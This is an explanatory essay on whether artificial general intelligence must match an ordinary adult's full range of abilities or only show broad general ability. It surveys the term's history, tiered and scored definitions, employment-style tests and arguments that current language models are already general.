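# Must AGI match everything an ordinary person can do, or is general ability enough?

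## What AGI means and where the disagreement lies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general ability, not limited to one kind of task. People disagree about how capable it has to be. For example, a system might prove theorems that most mathematicians could not, yet be unable to drive a car safely. Some people say such a system is not AGI, because an ordinary adult can drive. Others reply that a mind can be general and still be bad at driving, just as a person can be intelligent and unable to swim. The two sides may agree about everything the system can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

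Such lopsided abilities are familiar in AI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* observed that many computer systems could do complex mathematics while most robots could not fold laundry or twist a doorknob. The term "AGI" has since moved from research papers into company announcements. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither gave a definition or a test.

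Most of the systems that people now argue about are language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world to predict well. An AI agent, today usually built around a language model, carries out a task over several steps with tools such as a web browser. "Agent" has no settled definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with a definition from its competitor Anthropic, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use.

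A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In a typical benchmark for navigation, testers place an agent in surroundings it has never seen, count how often it reaches the goal, and mark it down for roundabout routes. The score is direct evidence only of how well the agent does those tasks. Much of the argument over AGI is about whether general ability can be inferred from such scores.

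### Where the term came from

The goal of building AGI is older than the term. When John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he meant machines with the general cognitive ability that people have, according to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). Three years later, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would, in the "visible future", handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) treats this passage as an early definition of general intelligence.

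The work proved much harder than its founders expected, and over the following decades researchers turned to narrow AI, programs that solve one type of problem at a time. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* argues that much of the intelligence in such a program belongs to the programmer, who works out how to reach a particular goal and builds that solution in. Success at one task settled little about intelligence, even in chess, which people had long taken as a stand-in for thinking. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts that the game mattered less in discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

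In the same year the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include managing a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. His test was whether the machine could take a person's place at work, and he did not require consciousness or any ability irrelevant to the job. A theorem-prover that cannot drive would fail this test, since much industrial and military work consists of operating vehicles.

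The phrase went largely unnoticed, and others came up with it independently. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, with the working title "Real AI", about attempts to build AI with broad capabilities. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought the title was too provocative because narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense". He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Springer published the book under that title in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use some years later.

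Accounts of who coined "AGI" differ slightly. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly, whereas Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says that Legg coined it and he did not. Goertzel also explains why the editors decided against "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", is an odd description of a chess program as strong as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Another attraction of "general intelligence" was that it recalled the *g* factor, the common factor that psychologists infer from how people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together.

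The original meaning of AGI does little to settle the dispute, because the term's history gives some support to each side. Goertzel's circle wanted a contrast with narrow AI, and a system can be broad without being as good as a person at any particular task. But the book was about broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond", and Legg and Goertzel later described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can.

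Goertzel himself later separated the two ideas. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) lists several meanings of "AGI", including intelligence roughly like that of humans, intelligence not tied to a highly specific set of tasks, and the ability to generalise to situations quite unlike those already met. Goertzel keeps "AGI" for the meanings that concern generality, and uses "Human-Capable AGI" for a system that is also at least as capable as people in every major aspect of human intelligence. He avoids the more usual "human-level" because a machine that matched people in every aspect would almost certainly far exceed them in many.

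### Breadth and level

These definitions involve both breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can handle, and level, which is how well it performs them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were, in Musser's description, "barely articulate", yet they could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models and that progress since then has been in level.

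Some definitions combine breadth and skill into a single measure. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence, in the informal version that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version adds up an agent's success over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. An agent that does moderately well in very many environments can in principle get the same score as one that does superbly in fewer. That may be acceptable for comparing agents overall, but it hides the difference that divides people over AGI. Breadth is itself a matter of degree. The same review calls driving a more general task than chess, although each looks like a single skill.

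*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg, 2023) makes the two dimensions explicit in a grid, with level down the side and breadth, divided only into "narrow" and "general", across the top. The table gives the paper's levels with some of its examples.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems, as rated in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing piecework through a computer |
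| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
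| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this cell is superintelligence) |

The last column is out of date because far more capable models have appeared since 2023, but the grid's two dimensions are still useful. From level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may reach a higher level on some. For example, the chatbots of 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy, and Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging" overall.

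They also placed earlier definitions of AGI on the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford held that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, a view that corresponds to level 1. Legg's definition fits level 2. The definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", comes closest to level 4. People who use the term may therefore mean anything from a system slightly better than an unskilled person to one better than 99% of skilled adults, and part of the disagreement over whether AGI exists is about which level should be called AGI.

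The columns are less exact than the rows. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make a system general, what share of them it must master, and whether some are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but probably short of 100 percent, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. But they also write that finding tasks people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because a system could master a very high share of tasks and still fail a few that people can typically do.

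### Three questions inside the dispute

People disagree about which tasks count toward AGI, how well a system must do them, and whether it must already have the skills or only be able to learn them.

The proposed tests for AGI involve very different tasks. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, would give an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, would send a machine into an ordinary American home to make a cup of coffee. Wozniak's test requires a body, and the main disagreement is over whether AGI needs one. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, as reported in Scientific American, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world when it became obvious that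 machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Morris and colleagues follow this usage. They say that physical skill adds to a system's generality but do not require it, and they would class even a fully self-driving car as narrow AI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call the exclusion of physical tasks unexplained, since these seem no harder to specify and test than mental ones. They regard it as a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Their criticism has force, because although Morris and colleagues remark that robots lag behind other AI systems, slow progress on a task does not show that the task is irrelevant.

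People who agree on which tasks AGI must do can still disagree about how well it must do them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pointed out that the models of 2023 could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages, take in more than text, and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues did not dispute this, and they accepted that generality matters. But they answered that a model that can write code or do mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

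Definitions of AGI are most often unclear about whether to count skills that a system could learn but doesn't yet have. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight notions of generality in use in machine learning, and distinguishes the capability to be trained for any task from the ability to perform many predefined ones. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan defines AGI in terms of learning, as a system with no fixed speciality that can learn as wide a variety of tasks as a person can. Goertzel used a similar idea in 2023 to argue that language models were narrow. They could do a wider range of tasks than any one person, but he thought that range was limited to what people had already put on the internet.

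Nobody doubts the general intelligence of an adult who has never learned to drive, because that adult could learn by taking lessons. A theorem-prover that could learn to drive from comparable lessons would be in much the same position, but one that engineers had to rebuild first would not. Goertzel considers it typical of narrow AI that people must reprogram a system whenever its task changes.

There are four positions on this question. The usual human standard requires an AGI to do the full range of tasks that an ordinary adult with ordinary training can do, so it excludes a theorem-prover that cannot drive. Others, including Agüera y Arcas, treat generality as a separate property, which a system can have even if it is worse than people at many things, including driving. A third group follows the AI researcher François Chollet, who describes intelligence as the ability to generalise and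 acquire new skills, and would ask how readily the theorem-prover could learn to drive. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) distinguishes Chollet's view from definitions based on human-level performance. A fourth group would drop the human yardstick altogether because, as Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point", although Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that Goertzel concedes economists and sociologists have good use for it.

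## The case for holding AGI to an ordinary person's full range

The "stock human standard" requires an AGI to match an ordinary adult's full range of abilities. Its supporters start from the fact that people are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. They argue that people show their generality in the whole range of things they do, so a system that lacks part of that range is less general than a person. They add that without this requirement, almost any program that attempts many different tasks would qualify as AGI.

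### The argument step by step

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from humans, calling them "the only existing example of general intelligence". Legg came to the same starting point after trying to do without it. The formal measure he devised with Hutter gives simpler environments more weight, but how simple an environment is depends on the choice of reference computer, which the theory does not settle. Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he now thinks it most natural to favour environments like the ones people live in. He said that human intelligence exists and has changed the world profoundly, and that machines that matched it would transform the economy.

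These are good reasons to use people as a reference point, but they don't show that a system has to match people to count as AGI. If birds were the only flying things anyone had seen, a machine that did everything a bird does would count as flying, but a machine that couldn't perch on a branch might still fly.

A collection of separate skills is not enough, however wide its range. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an imaginary "Kludge AI" that engineers make by joining the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Individual people are also bad at most tasks, as MIRI concedes, but they can take on fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary surroundings and carry what they learn from one domain to another. On this account, the range of things people do is evidence of an underlying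 capacity, and a long list of skills without that capacity would not amount to general intelligence.

A missing ability counts most heavily against a system when many tasks depend on it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten to be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose worst part limits its power. Their main example is a model that cannot store new memories and so has to relearn the context of its work in every conversation. Users get round this by giving the model very long texts to read each time, which is expensive and stops working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Lacking one particular skill usually limits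 a system far less, so an inability to drive is weaker evidence against its generality than an inability to remember, unless the bad driving comes from a broader weakness.

Low standards for AGI can also mislead people who are making practical decisions. Ng (2026) writes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. Companies that talk of reaching AGI within a few quarters usually have a much lower bar in mind. Ng, an AI researcher, has seen this mismatch mislead students into avoiding subjects they expect AGI to make pointless, and chief executives into planning investments around abilities that may not arrive in time. This is a reason for companies to use the word as the public does. It is a weaker argument about what generality requires, because it shows only that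 AGI needs some minimum level of performance, which could be well below an ordinary adult's.

### Jobs as the measure

Nilsson's employment test sets the standard in terms of paid work. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the 2005 passage in which he proposed it, along with a sample of the jobs he had in mind, including computer programmer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, took these from a public list of more than 1,500 jobs. He expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and he answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant: "After all, humans do all of those things."

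He later relaxed one condition, requiring only that machines be able to do the jobs, not that employers have actually automated them. One of his reasons was that many present jobs would probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had.

The trouble with Nilsson's answer is that no single human does all of those things, which humans do only collectively. MIRI suggests turning the test into a set of vocational exams, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial licence, and admits that this would be a bit "unfair" because probably no individual could pass a long list of them. The employment test is therefore much harder than the stock human standard when it is a fixed set of exams. MIRI defends it by arguing that an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train itself in all the required skills much faster than a person could.

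Nilsson's own proposal also depended on training. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a passage in which he rejected building a special-purpose system for each job. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught by people, to do any of thousands of jobs. Fifteen hundred separate programs might score perfectly on his measure, the fraction of jobs that machines can do, but they would not be the kind of system he wanted. An ordinary adult fits his description fairly well, since most people do one job but could learn many others.

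Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal because they thought it practically impossible to measure human generality comprehensively and in fine detail. They also required that a system take on new tasks without reprogramming. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did not meet this requirement. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and score relevant data by hand to move it into insurance or call-centre support. Adams and colleagues liken this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

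Ng has proposed a present-day variant of the employment test. A judge gives the candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. Over several days, the judge trains the candidate for a job, such as call-centre operator, and then has the candidate do it, with continuing feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Because the judge chooses the job and does not reveal it in advance, developers cannot tune their system to it, as they can with a published benchmark.

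Ng's test leaves out jobs like dishwasher and roofer's helper because everything happens through a computer. It is stricter than the usual human standard in one respect, because it compares the AI with a professional. Passing on one job would be weak evidence of generality, so many judges would need to try many different jobs.

### Searching for something the system cannot do

Legg's definition covers the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, whether or not anyone is paid for them. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he has since distinguished "minimal AGI" from "full AGI." A minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while a full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. The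 minimal version, which Legg expects several years before the full one, is close to the usual human standard without the physical tasks.

His test for minimal AGI has two stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of cognitive tasks for which human performance is known. If it does as well as people on all of them, other testers try to find an ordinary cognitive task that people can clearly do and the system cannot. In the version The Decoder describes, teams search for months with access to every detail of the system. If they find no such task, the system counts as a minimal AGI.

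The second stage makes up for the main defect of any fixed battery of tests, which is that developers can prepare for it. It also makes Legg's test an every-ability standard, under which a system fails if it lacks even one required ability. He told Patel he would want to be sure that the system "didn't have a gap". If a tester proposed driving through a construction zone, people would argue over whether driving is a cognitive task. But if everyone agreed that a task was relevant, no level of mathematical ability would make up for failing it.

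Testers may miss a weakness that exists, so the verdict depends on how good they are and how long they look. Legg accepts this. He told Patel that there may be something people can do and the machine cannot, but if nobody can find it with some effort, the machine is an AGI "for all practical purposes". Full access to the system helps, because testers who know how engineers built and trained it can guess where it is likely to be weak. The procedure leaves open what happens when engineers repair the failures that testers find. After enough repairs, a system might pass without being any better at handling unfamiliar tasks.

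### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to quantify the standard. They define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To decide what that involves, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Psychologists built it using factor analysis, which identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory divides a few broad abilities into narrower ones, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

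Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from the theory and make each worth 10 points out of 100. The table shows the points they awarded to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
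| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
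| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The score for each broad ability is the sum of points for narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, losing 2 points on induction and the point for adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. People grade each system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals.

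These totals are out of date. The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and developers have since released much stronger models.

Unlike Nilsson's test, the framework leaves out motor skills, touch and specialised know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude the first two because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. They describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and a system without specialised know-how could score 100 and still be unable to do many jobs. But the framework is more demanding than its definition sounds, because a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and many people with a college degree have not.

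Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that such tests are built on the assumption that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. When a person recalls a story from yesterday, a psychologist can reasonably infer a good deal about that person's memory, but an AI system might give the same answer by searching saved files. Hendrycks and colleagues share part of this concern and warn against mistaking such workarounds for the ability itself. But if the workaround let a system do everything that ordinary memory lets a person do, it is hard to see why the difference should matter to a standard based on what people can do.

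### A match throughout, or a high average?

The total in the table is an average, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. But the definition requires a match in both versatility and proficiency. The two agree at 100, because each ability is worth at most 10 points and a system needs full marks on every one to reach that total. Below 100, a system can have a high total and still fail to meet the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 with nothing for long-term memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They call the total potentially misleading for this reason and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

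People tend to quote the total score, and any pass mark below 100 turns the definition into an average-score standard. In a comment on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives odds on when a system will score 95 or more. A system could reach 95 with only half marks for long-term memory storage. The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage and reducing the others proportionally would lower GPT-5's total from 57 to about 51. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

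*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise low scores to different degrees. Each is calculated by raising every score to a power *p*, taking the mean, and then taking the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and the lower *p* is, the more the weakest scores pull down the result. If a system scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another, its ordinary average is 62.5. At *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the result is 50, and at *p* = −1 it is 40. With *p* far below zero, the result approaches the lowest score, 25, which is the score the system would get under a standard that requires every ability.

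Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58%, its total in the first version of the framework, to 24%. The direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, but making that number a thousand times larger would double GPT-5's geometric mean. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. Percentages on such different scales could easily be close by chance.

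Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Instead of a total score, they would report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of their ten faculties. They would treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a sign of significant cognitive weakness. This approach is closer to what the stock human standard requires, and it has the advantage of comparing systems with actual people. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking such robust comparisons and for not covering the full breadth of human cognition.

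The proposal was still largely a plan when it appeared in March 2026, and its example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking). *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

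### Reliability

A system may be able to do a task but fail at it too often to be useful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this objection in 2023 to Legg, who had defined AGI as "better than typical human performance" on nearly every cognitive task that ordinary people can do. Marcus considered this a large step down from his own definition of the year before, which called for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He said the models of 2023 could not reliably summarise a text without inventing anything, for example, or keep to the rules of chess after a modest amount of instruction. He also thought machines were far worse than typical human drivers at handling unusual circumstances on the road.

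Marcus makes two demands. The first is that a system be as dependable as people are at the things people do dependably. This follows directly from the usual human standard, since someone who drives safely only nine days out of ten can't drive in the sense that matters. The second goes beyond that standard. Marcus points out that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, and he thinks no AGI worthy of the name would get such calculations wrong. Perfect arithmetic is a sensible thing to want from a machine, but it can't be a condition of general intelligence if ordinary people are general intelligences without it.

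Marcus later signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he calls it extremely close to his own and prefers it to definitions based on profits or jobs, which he thinks confuse economics with cognition. He also has reservations, because developers can game the benchmarks and some of the weights seem to him fairly arbitrary.

For example, the score gives reliability only 4 points, for avoiding made-up facts, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of them. A system could therefore score 96 while regularly inventing facts. Reliability also fits badly into a list of abilities because it affects every other item on the list. It would make more sense to require a success rate on each task, based on how often ordinary people succeed.

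### The missing catalogue of human abilities

All these proposals depend on being able to say what people can do. Newman, in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, objects that people in AI predict systems that can do everything a person can, yet nobody has bothered to describe what that is. The essay opens with Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. Benchmarks cover whatever is easy to measure, and Newman says AI has progressed quickly on them because it is easiest to train on tasks with a clear measure of success.

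One unmeasured task Newman describes is planning a child's summer. The planner has to find out what the child likes, check which camps have places, fit the dates around friends and relatives, and keep track of hundreds of constraints through conversations that stop and start over weeks. Another example is customer support at a software company, where much of the skill is learning the common problems on the job and knowing when to ask a colleague for help. Newman discussed such tasks with a group of researchers, investors and others, who broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage.

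There are partial catalogues of what people do, such as Nilsson's list of jobs. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* reviews several classifications of human abilities, then proposes one with 14 abilities for describing AI systems. None of these comes close to a full inventory.

The best reply is that a test does not need a complete list of what people can do. Legg conceded to Patel that the list is so large that nobody will ever have all of it, and his search for failures is a way to test without one. Examiners testing whether a person speaks English likewise cannot list every English sentence, but they can try a wide variety and follow up wherever the speaker seems weak. Testers who had read Newman's essay could add a summer of camps to their search.

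This reply works better for judging a finished system than for predicting when one will arrive. If months of searching turn up no failures, that is good evidence about the system being tested, even without a catalogue. But a forecaster has to know which abilities are still missing and how hard each will be to add, and Newman was mainly concerned with forecasts. Slow tasks are a problem even when testing a finished system, because testers need months to find out whether it can learn a job over months.

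## The case that general ability counts even below the human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that artificial general intelligence and human-level AI are different things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can study both and design an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets people learn so many fields that evolution never prepared them for. Chimpanzees have much less of it, and a narrow AI program has none. DeepMind's AlphaGo could plan how to win a game of Go, but it could not have worked out that a prank call in the night would leave its opponent tired the next day, because it could not learn about telephones or sleep.

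People also have abilities that evolved for particular purposes, such as walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another. The general capacity arose in animals that already had these abilities, so people have both. An engineer might build the general capacity alone. The result could be a below-human general intelligence, which can handle or learn many domains but performs worse than people overall. Yudkowsky thinks it might be a kind of mind that nobody has yet seen or imagined, quite unlike a person with a disability.

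### Do the premises hold?

Experiments give mixed support to the claim that wide learning separates people from chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. As *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, but the children were far better at social ones. Herrmann's group concluded that the results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis.

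Toddlers are a poor test of Yudkowsky's claim, though, because the claim is about what people can eventually learn. The battery may also be too coarse. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys did about as well as apes. Other experiments fit the claim better. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, children are more willing than chimpanzees to replace a solution they have learned with a new, more efficient one.

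If people learn so widely because they are good at learning from each other, as the children's social advantage suggests, their breadth depends partly on a social skill. This is a problem because Yudkowsky counts at least some social skills among the special equipment that a general mind might lack. But a machine may be able to get the same benefit another way. A language model learns what people know from their writing, without growing up among them.

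People clearly have equipment specialized for certain tasks, since they find it easier to learn to walk than to learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. Yudkowsky claims only that nobody knows of a reason why a mind couldn't be general without that equipment. Musser points out that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. These people developed with all the usual human equipment, so they don't show that a mind could become general without it, but they do show that a mind can lose a major ability and keep many of its others.

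This establishes that "general" and "as good as a person" are separate ideas, but it leaves open whether any existing machine is general.

### Language models as an existing case

In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the day were already AGI. They pointed to the models' range of topics, languages and kinds of input, and to their ability to take instruction, which matters most to the argument. Someone could tell a model that "equiantonyms" are pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. Nobody had trained the model on that task, and the word was new to it, but it could attempt an answer from the description alone.

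Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider a system narrow if its engineers chose its tasks in advance, however many they chose. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, dealt only with bacterial infections. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, likewise observes that landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaFold were each trained for a particular purpose. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) instead treat generality as learning many tasks at once, and would measure it by breadth and reliability of performance. That is easier to test, but it would credit MIRI's Kludge AI for every narrow program that engineers added to it. Counting only tasks that the engineers didn't foresee avoids this problem.

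Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the AI models of 2023 to the 1945 computer ENIAC. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than later machines, but historians recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do very different things. The comparison illustrates well that something can be general while performing at a low level. It is less helpful on intelligence, because ENIAC's programmers had to work out how to solve each problem themselves.

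*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus and Davis, 2023) argues that a technology doesn't become intelligent when people find new uses for it. Graphics chips were developed for video games and later used to train neural networks, and the World Wide Web began as a tool for scientists to share papers and became a place to shop. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because someone has to write a new program before a graphics chip can do a new job, whereas a language model can often start from a one-sentence description and work out the steps itself.

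Marcus and Davis were on firmer ground when they attacked the claim that models could competently perform "pretty much any information task" that people can do in language with a measurable result. They noted that Marcus's nine-year-old could multiply five-digit numbers better than a language model, that no model could competently cross-examine a hostile witness, and that nobody outside the companies knew how many law exams a model had seen in training. These objections concern how well the models performed and whether the tasks were new to them. A model that multiplies badly may still be general, but its score on an exam it has already seen is not evidence of generality.

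In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that models had crossed a threshold, yet they also call general intelligence continuous and want a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes-or-no answer. The two claims are compatible if the threshold concerns which tasks people can set and the continuum concerns how well the system does them. Agüera y Arcas made much the same point to Musser in September 2026. He called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He argued that once a model has language, there is no fixed limit to the tasks people can set it. It can also use other programs where it is weak.

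But a chatbot that replied to every request with a vague remark would accept an unlimited range of tasks and accomplish none of them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves describe an earlier chatbot, Mitsuku, that sometimes fooled people by changing the subject and reciting a coherent passage of text. So an open-ended range of requests isn't enough for generality, which also requires some level of success.

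### Breadth, depth and three tiers of evidence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are generally intelligent. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that their standard for general intelligence requires both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within those domains.

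Chen and colleagues do not require perfection, because nobody has perfect knowledge even of their own subject. Nor do they require a system to do everything, since people have general intelligence even though they cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. A system can also work quite differently from a human brain, and it need not surpass people. They argue along similar lines that a machine can have general intelligence even if it has no body or learns slowly. They accept that general intelligence has no sharp boundary and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. But people can recognise clear cases without an exact threshold, and can tell that a human being has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

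In place of a single test, they set out three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
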